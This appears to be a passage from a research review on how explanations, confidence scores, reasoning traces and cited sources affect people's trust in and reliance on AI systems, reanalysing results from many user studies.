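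People using everyday software don't usually ask for explanations. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, studied systems whose mistakes do little harm, such as search suggestions and automatic playlists. They interviewed 21 people and, in another study, had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. The interviewees often had a workable idea of how a system operated without an explanation, and expected that reading one would take more effort than it was worth.

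The 7 per cent figure suggests that an assistant that explains every action will mostly interrupt people, and that a link they can open when they want it is the better design for low-stakes tasks. Explanations may still be useful, because the 7 per cent may include the very occasions when something went wrong.

The stakes are higher with an intelligent tutor, because its advice can affect what a student learns. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) studied a tutor that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems, such as filling in a timetable without clashes. The tutor had learned from earlier students' data which ways of using the program were associated with poor learning, and it gave hints to students who used it in those ways. The researchers added pages that explained why a student had received a hint and how the tutor had chosen it. Of the 72 students,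 47 received at least one hint, 30 of them with access to the explanations and 17 without.

Six of the 30 students with access to explanations never opened one. Some found the hints clear enough already, and others hadn't wanted hints. The 24 who did open one gave higher ratings than the 17 without access for how much they trusted the tutor to give appropriate hints (p = 0.009), how helpful they found the hints and how much they wanted them again. This is one of the clearer positive results for trust, but part of the difference may come from which students were compared. The researchers excluded the six who had ignored the explanations, at least one of whom had found the hints useless, but could not identify and exclude similar students from the group without access.

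The explanations did not raise learning overall, but their effects varied between students. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with them, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because the explanation pages contained so much text. Students who enjoy demanding thought spent longer looking at the pages. Conati and colleagues did not find that any of these traits changed the effect on trust, though with 41 students they could have missed such a difference.

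The group later adapted the explanations for students who score low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thinking, since such students seldom open explanations but might benefit from them. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports that these students then used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. So a lack of interest in explanations may stem partly from how designers present them.

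### Understanding, fairness or competence?

There is little evidence that understanding alone causes trust. Explanations helped the art recommender's users understand it better but did not clearly make them trust it more. The tutor's students trusted its hints more when these were explained, but did not report understanding significantly better why they had received them. Fair treatment is a plausible cause of trust when a decision harms someone, as a low grade does, but the only evidence for it here is one experiment whose trust score does not separate fairness from accuracy. Fairness probably matters less for an email sorter, which people are more likely to find clumsy than unfair.

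The evidence better fits the view that people mainly want to know whether a system is competent. Pupils who received real explanations thought the mathematics website more competent, and people thought less of an image classifier whose explanations made no sense. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports an experiment with a prediction task in which people did not reliably trust an interpretable model more than an opaque one. Showing them how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect on trust. This is what we would expect on that view, because a record of results is more direct evidence of competence than an account of how a model works.

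If people read explanations as evidence of competence, explanations should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a poor one. A second analysis of the art recommender, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), supports this. Users' opinions of the program's competence were related to its recall (the share of suitable works it recommended) only if they had seen explanations. Across studies of good and poor systems, the correlation between explanations and trust would then be weak on average and vary widely, as in the meta-analysis, though differences in questionnaires and tasks could produce the same pattern.

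## Do explanations help people trust the right answers and doubt the wrong ones?

An explanation can be useful without raising anyone's trust, if it leads people to accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Haag combined 33 experiments from 27 articles to test whether explanations improve people's decisions. In each experiment, people chose between fixed options and the researchers knew the right answer. One analysis compared AI advice that included explanations with no help, using data from about 4,589 participants. Another compared it with AI advice without explanations, using data from 7,706. The effects below are differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

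| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI advice alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| AI advice alone, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
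| AI advice alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with unaided decisions mostly reflects the value of the advice, because the unaided group had neither advice nor explanations. Adding explanations to advice gives only a very small gain in accuracy over advice alone. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person with explanations would be more accurate only about 52.5 per cent of the time.

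Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking, for instance, whether the researchers had documented how they assigned people to groups and whether they had dropped many participants from the analysis. Experiments with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits of explanations over advice alone. Without the high-risk experiments, the effect falls to 0.07 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

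Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or harm. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people judged loan applications. Counterfactuals improved their accuracy, while feature attributions were easier to understand but did not improve it. Counterfactuals also made people rely on the AI more when it was right, so part of the gain may have come from people being more willing to accept its answers.

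Accuracy alone can't show whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it can rise when people accept more of all the advice they get. A net effect near zero could also be a gain on right answers offset by an equal loss on wrong ones. To distinguish these possibilities, experiments need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Confidence scores and explanations

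An AI's confidence score is a simpler aid than an explanation. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, then chose whether to switch to the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence score, given as how often it was correct on similar individuals, for example 8 times out of 10. The researchers drew the cases evenly from five levels of confidence, so the AI was unsure about many of them.

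When people saw the AI's confidence scores, they chose its prediction more often when the score was high, as calibrated trust requires. Without the scores, they chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. But seeing the scores didn't make their final decisions more accurate. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so those who rejected an uncertain prediction usually had no better answer of their own.

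Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations on nine more people, who saw bar charts of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers hoped that when the AI was unsure, the bars would be short or point in different directions, and that people would take this as a warning. Instead, people followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence, as did people who saw no extra information. But nine people is a very small sample, and the researchers recruited them after the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to all the conditions.

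Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test, with 1,626 recruits and about 100 people in each condition of the final analysis. They noted that in earlier studies the AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised, so any explanation that made people follow the AI more often would improve their decisions. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time. Participants earned money for correct answers, and on the reviews they could not earn the largest bonuses just by copying the AI.

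Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, which was a short written argument for the logic questions and highlighting of the most influential words for the reviews. Others saw explanations for the two most likely answers, and still others saw an adaptive version that added the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

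No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights with ones a person had chosen, accuracy still did not improve, so poor highlights were probably not the main problem.

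One reason may be that participants could already use the confidence score to decide which reviews to read more carefully. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI got eight wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident.

The average also hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and that seeing such obvious mistakes made them more careful.

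Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent said the AI's assistance was useful when it came with adaptive explanations chosen by a person, compared with 57 per cent when it came with confidence alone. A designer who asked only for opinions would have wrongly concluded that these explanations worked.

### Making people think first

People might use explanations better if they thought about the problem before seeing the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt a quick decision and prompt a more careful one. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis.

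The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

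Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The results for these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
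| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people working alone still did far better on the same meals. Across all meals, the forcing designs brought no significant gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. That difference may be due to chance, but we would expect it if the designs made people more sceptical in general as well as better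 at spotting errors.

People found the forcing designs more complex. The differences in trust and liking were too small to be sure of, but participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only participants who enjoy demanding thought did significantly better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

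Buçinca and colleagues gave an explanation to everyone who had the AI's help, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations caused any over-reliance. It does show that people can miss an error even when they have an explanation that would help them find it. On the meals the AI got wrong, the main source of carbohydrates was visible in the photograph but missing from the AI's list.

### Experiments from 2026

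Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, expected explanations to make wrong outputs easier to notice, but found signs of the opposite. They collected the data in 2022 from 218 people, who read six applicants' CVs and rated how well each applicant suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. With each CV, participants saw a suitability score from an AI, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how grades, work experience and three other factors had affected the score.

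The charts gave people a way to catch the errors. For example, the chart beside one wrong score showed the applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, even though the CV showed that the grade was above average.

Participants noticed errors to some extent. On a scale of 0 to 100, their ratings were on average about 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 from the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, while the charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues also found that the charts made people feel they understood the system better, though trust ratings hardly differed.

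This result came from an exploratory analysis, after the predicted effect had failed to appear, so it needs to be replicated. The effect was also small, with seeing the charts accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people departed from the wrong scores. Still, the result agrees with those for the beer reviews and logic questions. People could also partly accept the advice because it was a continuous score, which is closer to many real decisions than accepting or rejecting an answer outright.

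Another experiment suggests how explanations could have mixed effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, with an AI set to be right only half of the time. About half of them saw explanations of how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. Participants who thought the AI was more transparent tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with switching more often from right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers controlled for trust and responsibility, however, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches.

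The shift of responsibility could plausibly make people check less. However, Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, not people's feelings about the AI, so they can't show that trust or responsibility caused the bad switches. The explanations correlated only weakly with bad switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses in advance might make them more careful. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. They asked 418 people across the UK to assess an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For each of 15 cases, everyone saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Only the introduction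 varied. Some people saw no example predictions, others saw confident examples, uncertain ones or one of each, and a final group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

The warning made little difference. People who received it rated individual cases differently from those who saw no examples, but only in some of the analyses. The two groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire no longer differed once the researchers had allowed for how inclined people already were to trust AI. People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising, because they didn't learn the true diagnoses and so had no direct way to find out when the AI had been wrong.

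How well a person's ratings matched the AI's performance depended much more on which set of 15 cases they saw. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but their measure would produce much of this pattern even if people had noticed nothing. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would be 10 points out if the AI was right on 60 per cent of their cases, and 30 points out if it was right on 40 per cent. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well ratings matched performance, but only 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

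### When does an explanation help?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In the paper's main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, they can only take the AI's word or solve the maze themselves, which may take minutes. If the AI draws the path, they can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

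The same kind of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise from the opening lines of a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An AI that labelled such a review positive would be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may reject the correct answer.

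Verification can also work in only one direction. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong, but not that the maze has no solution. And if the AI claims to have found the nearest of three exits, drawing the path to it doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the other two paths and compare them. Fok and Weld predict that showing all three paths would help.

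On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than one might expect, at least for a single decision. If the AI found the path by some other method and drew it afterwards, the drawing doesn't show how the AI found the path, but the person can still check it. A complete list of a model's weights is faithful, but nobody can use it to find out whether a particular loan applicant will repay.

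Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the person's choices instead. People can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or check the answer, and they weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking cheaper, and only if a correct decision is worth the effort that remains. In a simple version, assuming that a check catches every mistake, a person should check when

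(1 − believed accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a user believes that their email assistant files 90 per cent of messages correctly and that recovering from a mistake takes two minutes. Checking a message then saves 0.1 × 120 = 12 seconds on average. If the user has to open and read the message to check it, which takes 20 seconds, they do better to accept everything. If the assistant shows the message's key sentence beside the folder, checking might take 5 seconds, which makes it worthwhile.

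The same calculation shows how an explanation could backfire. If reading the reasons convinces the user that the assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, a check seems to save only 3.6 seconds, so even a 5-second check no longer seems worthwhile, although the assistant is no more accurate than before. Checking is more worthwhile when mistakes are more serious. If a misfiled message could mean a missed flight, even a slow check is worth making.

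### How well do these accounts fit the results?

Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results and judged whether each explanation had let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where they judged that it had, people with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In 21 of the other cases, people with the AI's help did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The split is impressively clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stronger test would have one group of people rate how easy the answers are to verify, then use those ratings to predict the results of new experiments.

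Most of the explanations in the experiments above failed to help because users couldn't verify the AI's answers from them. A bar chart can't establish what a stranger earns, and highlighted words in a beer review don't prove its overall verdict. Written arguments for answers to logic questions have a similar weakness, because someone can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, as Bansal and colleagues had to do to produce explanations for the AI's wrong answers.

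Verification can't be the only way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A confidence score doesn't let people verify an answer, yet it helped people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment choose when to follow the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim, which is about what explanations add. For designers, a well-calibrated confidence score may therefore be more useful than an explanation that can't be checked.

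Spotting a wrong answer also helps little if the person can't find a better one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time and explains itself so well that people always know when it is wrong. With its help, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent, while someone who is right 50 per cent of the time would reach only 55 per cent. Something similar happened in the income experiment, where people had a useful sign that the AI might be wrong but no better answer of their own.

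The results for the meals and the job applicants are harder for the verification account to explain. In both cases, the explanation contained evidence of the error, and people could compare it with a photograph or a CV, but many still followed the AI. On the cost–benefit account, they did so because comparing takes effort and they had little to gain from it. This account also fits the effect of the forcing designs, since a person who has already chosen an ingredient, or who has to wait 30 seconds anyway, can compare their own idea with the AI's with little extra effort.

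But we can account for almost any result afterwards by supposing that checking was too much trouble, unless somebody measures the trouble separately, for instance by timing how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation. Another possible reason is that participants did not know enough about carbohydrates to notice what was missing, since even those working alone found the right ingredient only about half of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of weighing up each case, and treat the presence of explanations as a sign of that competence.

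The two accounts are compatible, and together they give a designer three conditions to test. An explanation should contain evidence about whether the answer is right, the user should be able to check it faster than they could do the task, and a mistake should matter enough to make checking worthwhile. "Moved to the bin because you binned four messages from this sender" gives the assistant's reason, but it doesn't help the user check whether today's message is unwanted. Showing the subject line "Your flight has been rescheduled" helps the user decide, even though it reveals nothing about what the assistant has learned.

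Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and they accept that faithful explanations may still help people understand a system better over time and find its faults. Someone who reads once that the assistant bins everything from the airline can foresee that it will bin a flight notice, and can change the rule instead of checking every message. Participants in these experiments judged one case after another and couldn't change the system, so the results can't show how large this benefit might be.

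## What do language models' reasoning and written explanations do to trust?

Bansal and colleagues needed people to write convincing explanations for wrong answers to logic questions. A language model can now produce them on request. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct for each of 12 questions. Each time, it wrote a fluent paragraph defending the error, much like the ones it produced when they simply asked the question.

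A language model's reasoning and written explanations don't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, and users of the best-known chatbots appear to see a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Reading this text may still help people judge answers more accurately than seeing the answers alone, or it may just lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

### Traces, summaries and arguments

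Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text on problems that people could not easily check. They randomly assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five conditions. Everyone saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay.

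One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

The researchers report precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the acceptance rate of wrong answers:

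acceptance rate of wrong answers = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

With the full trace, recall was 76.0 per cent and precision was 57.9 per cent, so people accepted about 55 per cent of the wrong answers (0.760 × (1 ÷ 0.579 − 1)).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
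| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 56% |
| One-sided argument | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion about traces. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by only 2. Another table, which seems to include a few more participants, shows 54 per cent acceptance of wrong answers both with and without the trace. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was also the same for people who saw the trace as for people who saw both sides of the argument. "Persuasive but not informative"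 fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but it also produced a wider gap than no explanation did.

The paper's own index of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest, at 47 per cent, among people who saw no explanation, and was 42 per cent among those who saw the trace. Palod and colleagues discount the 47 per cent figure, arguing that people without explanations knew too little to judge the answers, but they recruited the same kind of people for every group.

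The trace and the two-sided arguments seemed to work differently. People who saw the trace accepted more answers overall. People who saw arguments for and against accepted about 57 per cent, the same share as people who saw only the answers, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Which is better would depend on how often the assistant is right. If the acceptance rates in the table held for an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would judge 73 per cent of its answers correctly with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided arguments. For an assistant right only 20 per cent of the time, the figures would be 51 and 56 per cent.

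These results rest on about 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each condition. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error for a difference between two groups in acceptance of wrong answers at about 14 points either way, so the 6-point drop with arguments for and against could easily be chance. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, only just more than the margin of 13, and widened the discrimination gap by 13 points, with a margin of about 19. The true margins are probably larger, because each person made eight judgements, which are not independent. The study is therefore too small to show that any of these explanations improved discrimination, or that one worked better than another. But the results make it unlikely that traces greatly increase acceptance of wrong answers in this setting.

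The breakdown by familiarity is even less reliable. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or couldn't solve the problem. When they couldn't solve it, they judged answers best with the trace (59 per cent correct, against 47 per cent with no explanation). When they thought they might, they did best with arguments for and against (64 per cent), and when they already knew the solution, they did best with no explanation (80 per cent). Some of these percentages may rest on little more than a dozen judgements, and we would expect noise to change the ranking of the conditions from group to group.

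### When an explanation feels helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 57 per cent of the traces. A different model had written the arguments afterwards, so the text people most often found helpful for understanding the process had the least connection to it. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 ChatGPT users took its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it reached an answer. Three users who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

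The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of judgements behind them. For the full trace they are:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person found the trace helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Person did not | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer almost regardless of whether it was right. Nearly all of their success in telling right answers from wrong ones came when they did not find the trace helpful. So the criticism that traces persuade without informing does apply to traces that satisfy the reader. A trace that is hard to follow may act as a warning. However, people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise its reasoning.

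If confusing traces do serve as a warning, turning them into neat summaries could remove it. People found the trace helpful for 62 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones. For summaries, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent, so how helpful a summary seemed was an even weaker sign of whether the answer was right. These differences could also be due to chance. A larger comparison of traces and summaries would be worth running because most users see summaries.

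*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people responded to reasoning chains that contained deliberate errors. The more people agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it, the fewer errors they detected. This correlation may mean that trust made people careless, or that people who overlooked an error had no reason to lose trust.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each question, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, had two possible answers, and Theta was right on half of the eight. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

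| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The changes from this baseline are therefore more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. Explanations and sources both made people accept more right answers. Explanations also made them accept more wrong answers, while sources made them accept fewer, as a designer would want.

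Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the protection against wrong answers, as people accepted them 77 per cent of the time instead of 68. It also made people accept right answers more often. At these rates, if the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, people would end up with more correct answers from sources with an explanation than from sources alone. Kim and colleagues make the same point without giving a figure. For a good assistant, the display that best prevents over-reliance may not give the best results overall.

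Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question in 71 per cent of cases when it was right and 65 per cent when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28 per cent. This could matter for an assistant that learns through conversation, because a user who is satisfied with a wrong answer won't ask the question that might expose the mistake.

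The sources seem to have influenced people partly just by being there, since people opened a link in only 26 per cent of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. This may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. Even people who opened a link were usually wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

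Some participants treated missing links as a warning, and one called their absence "a red flag". That rule would work poorly for a system that invents its sources, as chatbots sometimes do. All the links in the experiment were real, so it can't show how people respond to fake ones.

ChatGPT contradicted itself in 3 of the 12 false explanations. In one, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the population as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83 per cent of those with a consistent one. The contradictions may have caused this difference, but they all belonged to three particular questions, which people may have found easier to doubt for other reasons.

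Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help readers who miss them, but it wouldn't help with the other nine false explanations, which were internally consistent.

### Length and stated confidence

Earlier experiments tested whether people can tell from a model's wording how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all far weaker than current models. Their 301 participants read an answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs.

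The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence thus contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

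In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models state that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Some explanations gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with explanations that gave no reasons. Both scores were low partly because the researchers had assigned the statements of confidence regardless of the model's actual confidence.

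They then reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it is a reanalysis, not a test of an assistant that adjusts its wording to its confidence. People's final answers also didn't become more accurate, for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment: people who doubted the model usually had no better answer. When participants overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time.

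Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model whose internal confidence is fairly accurate produces text that sounds sure of everything. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has generated an answer, text that supports it is the most likely to follow. These experiments tested neither possibility. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of related work, Koch (2026) adds that people who read a fluent explanation may also overestimate how much they have understood.

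Adding a general warning takes less work than rewording every answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a warning and two other changes to GPT-4o's advice on 400 people. Some people saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, some saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and others received guidance that left them to work out the answer. Everyone answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that might be good or bad.

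These changes reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more of the good advice, so appropriate reliance generally didn't improve. Only the disclaimer improved it, on the logic questions but not on the jars. Guidance without an answer helped people keep their own correct judgements, though they took considerably longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, perhaps because it shows uncertainty about the next word rather than about the facts. For example, a model may give "car" and "vehicle" similar probabilities even when there is little uncertainty about what hit the wall.

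In some conditions, people also grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had used it. Bo and colleagues asked each person only two questions of each kind, so they could say little about how individuals adjust over time. Still, their results make sense if a disclaimer mainly makes people more sceptical. Because the disclaimer is the same for every answer, it can't by itself show people which answers to doubt.

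### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Few people in Kim and colleagues' experiment followed the links, but they might have used the evidence more if it had been easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

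This time 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of about 37 points, which is far wider than any in Palod and colleagues' experiment. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks differed and someone who chose to do more research had not necessarily concluded that the AI was wrong. But Fok and Weld would predict a wide gap when people can check the answer.

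Written explanations made little difference. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
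| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Participants who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, but did about as well as those without one. An explanation can therefore save time by summarising the evidence. Relying on it would be risky if the summary were wrong, although some participants said they caught the AI's errors because its explanation did not match the documents.

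Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). The paper also reports that these people followed the AI's verdicts more, but it gives a positive correlation for all participants together and a negative one within each of the three groups. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so this result needs checking.

The surface features of evidence can also affect how much people trust it. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from documents, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. Some trusted documents with statistics more, though they couldn't know where the numbers came from.

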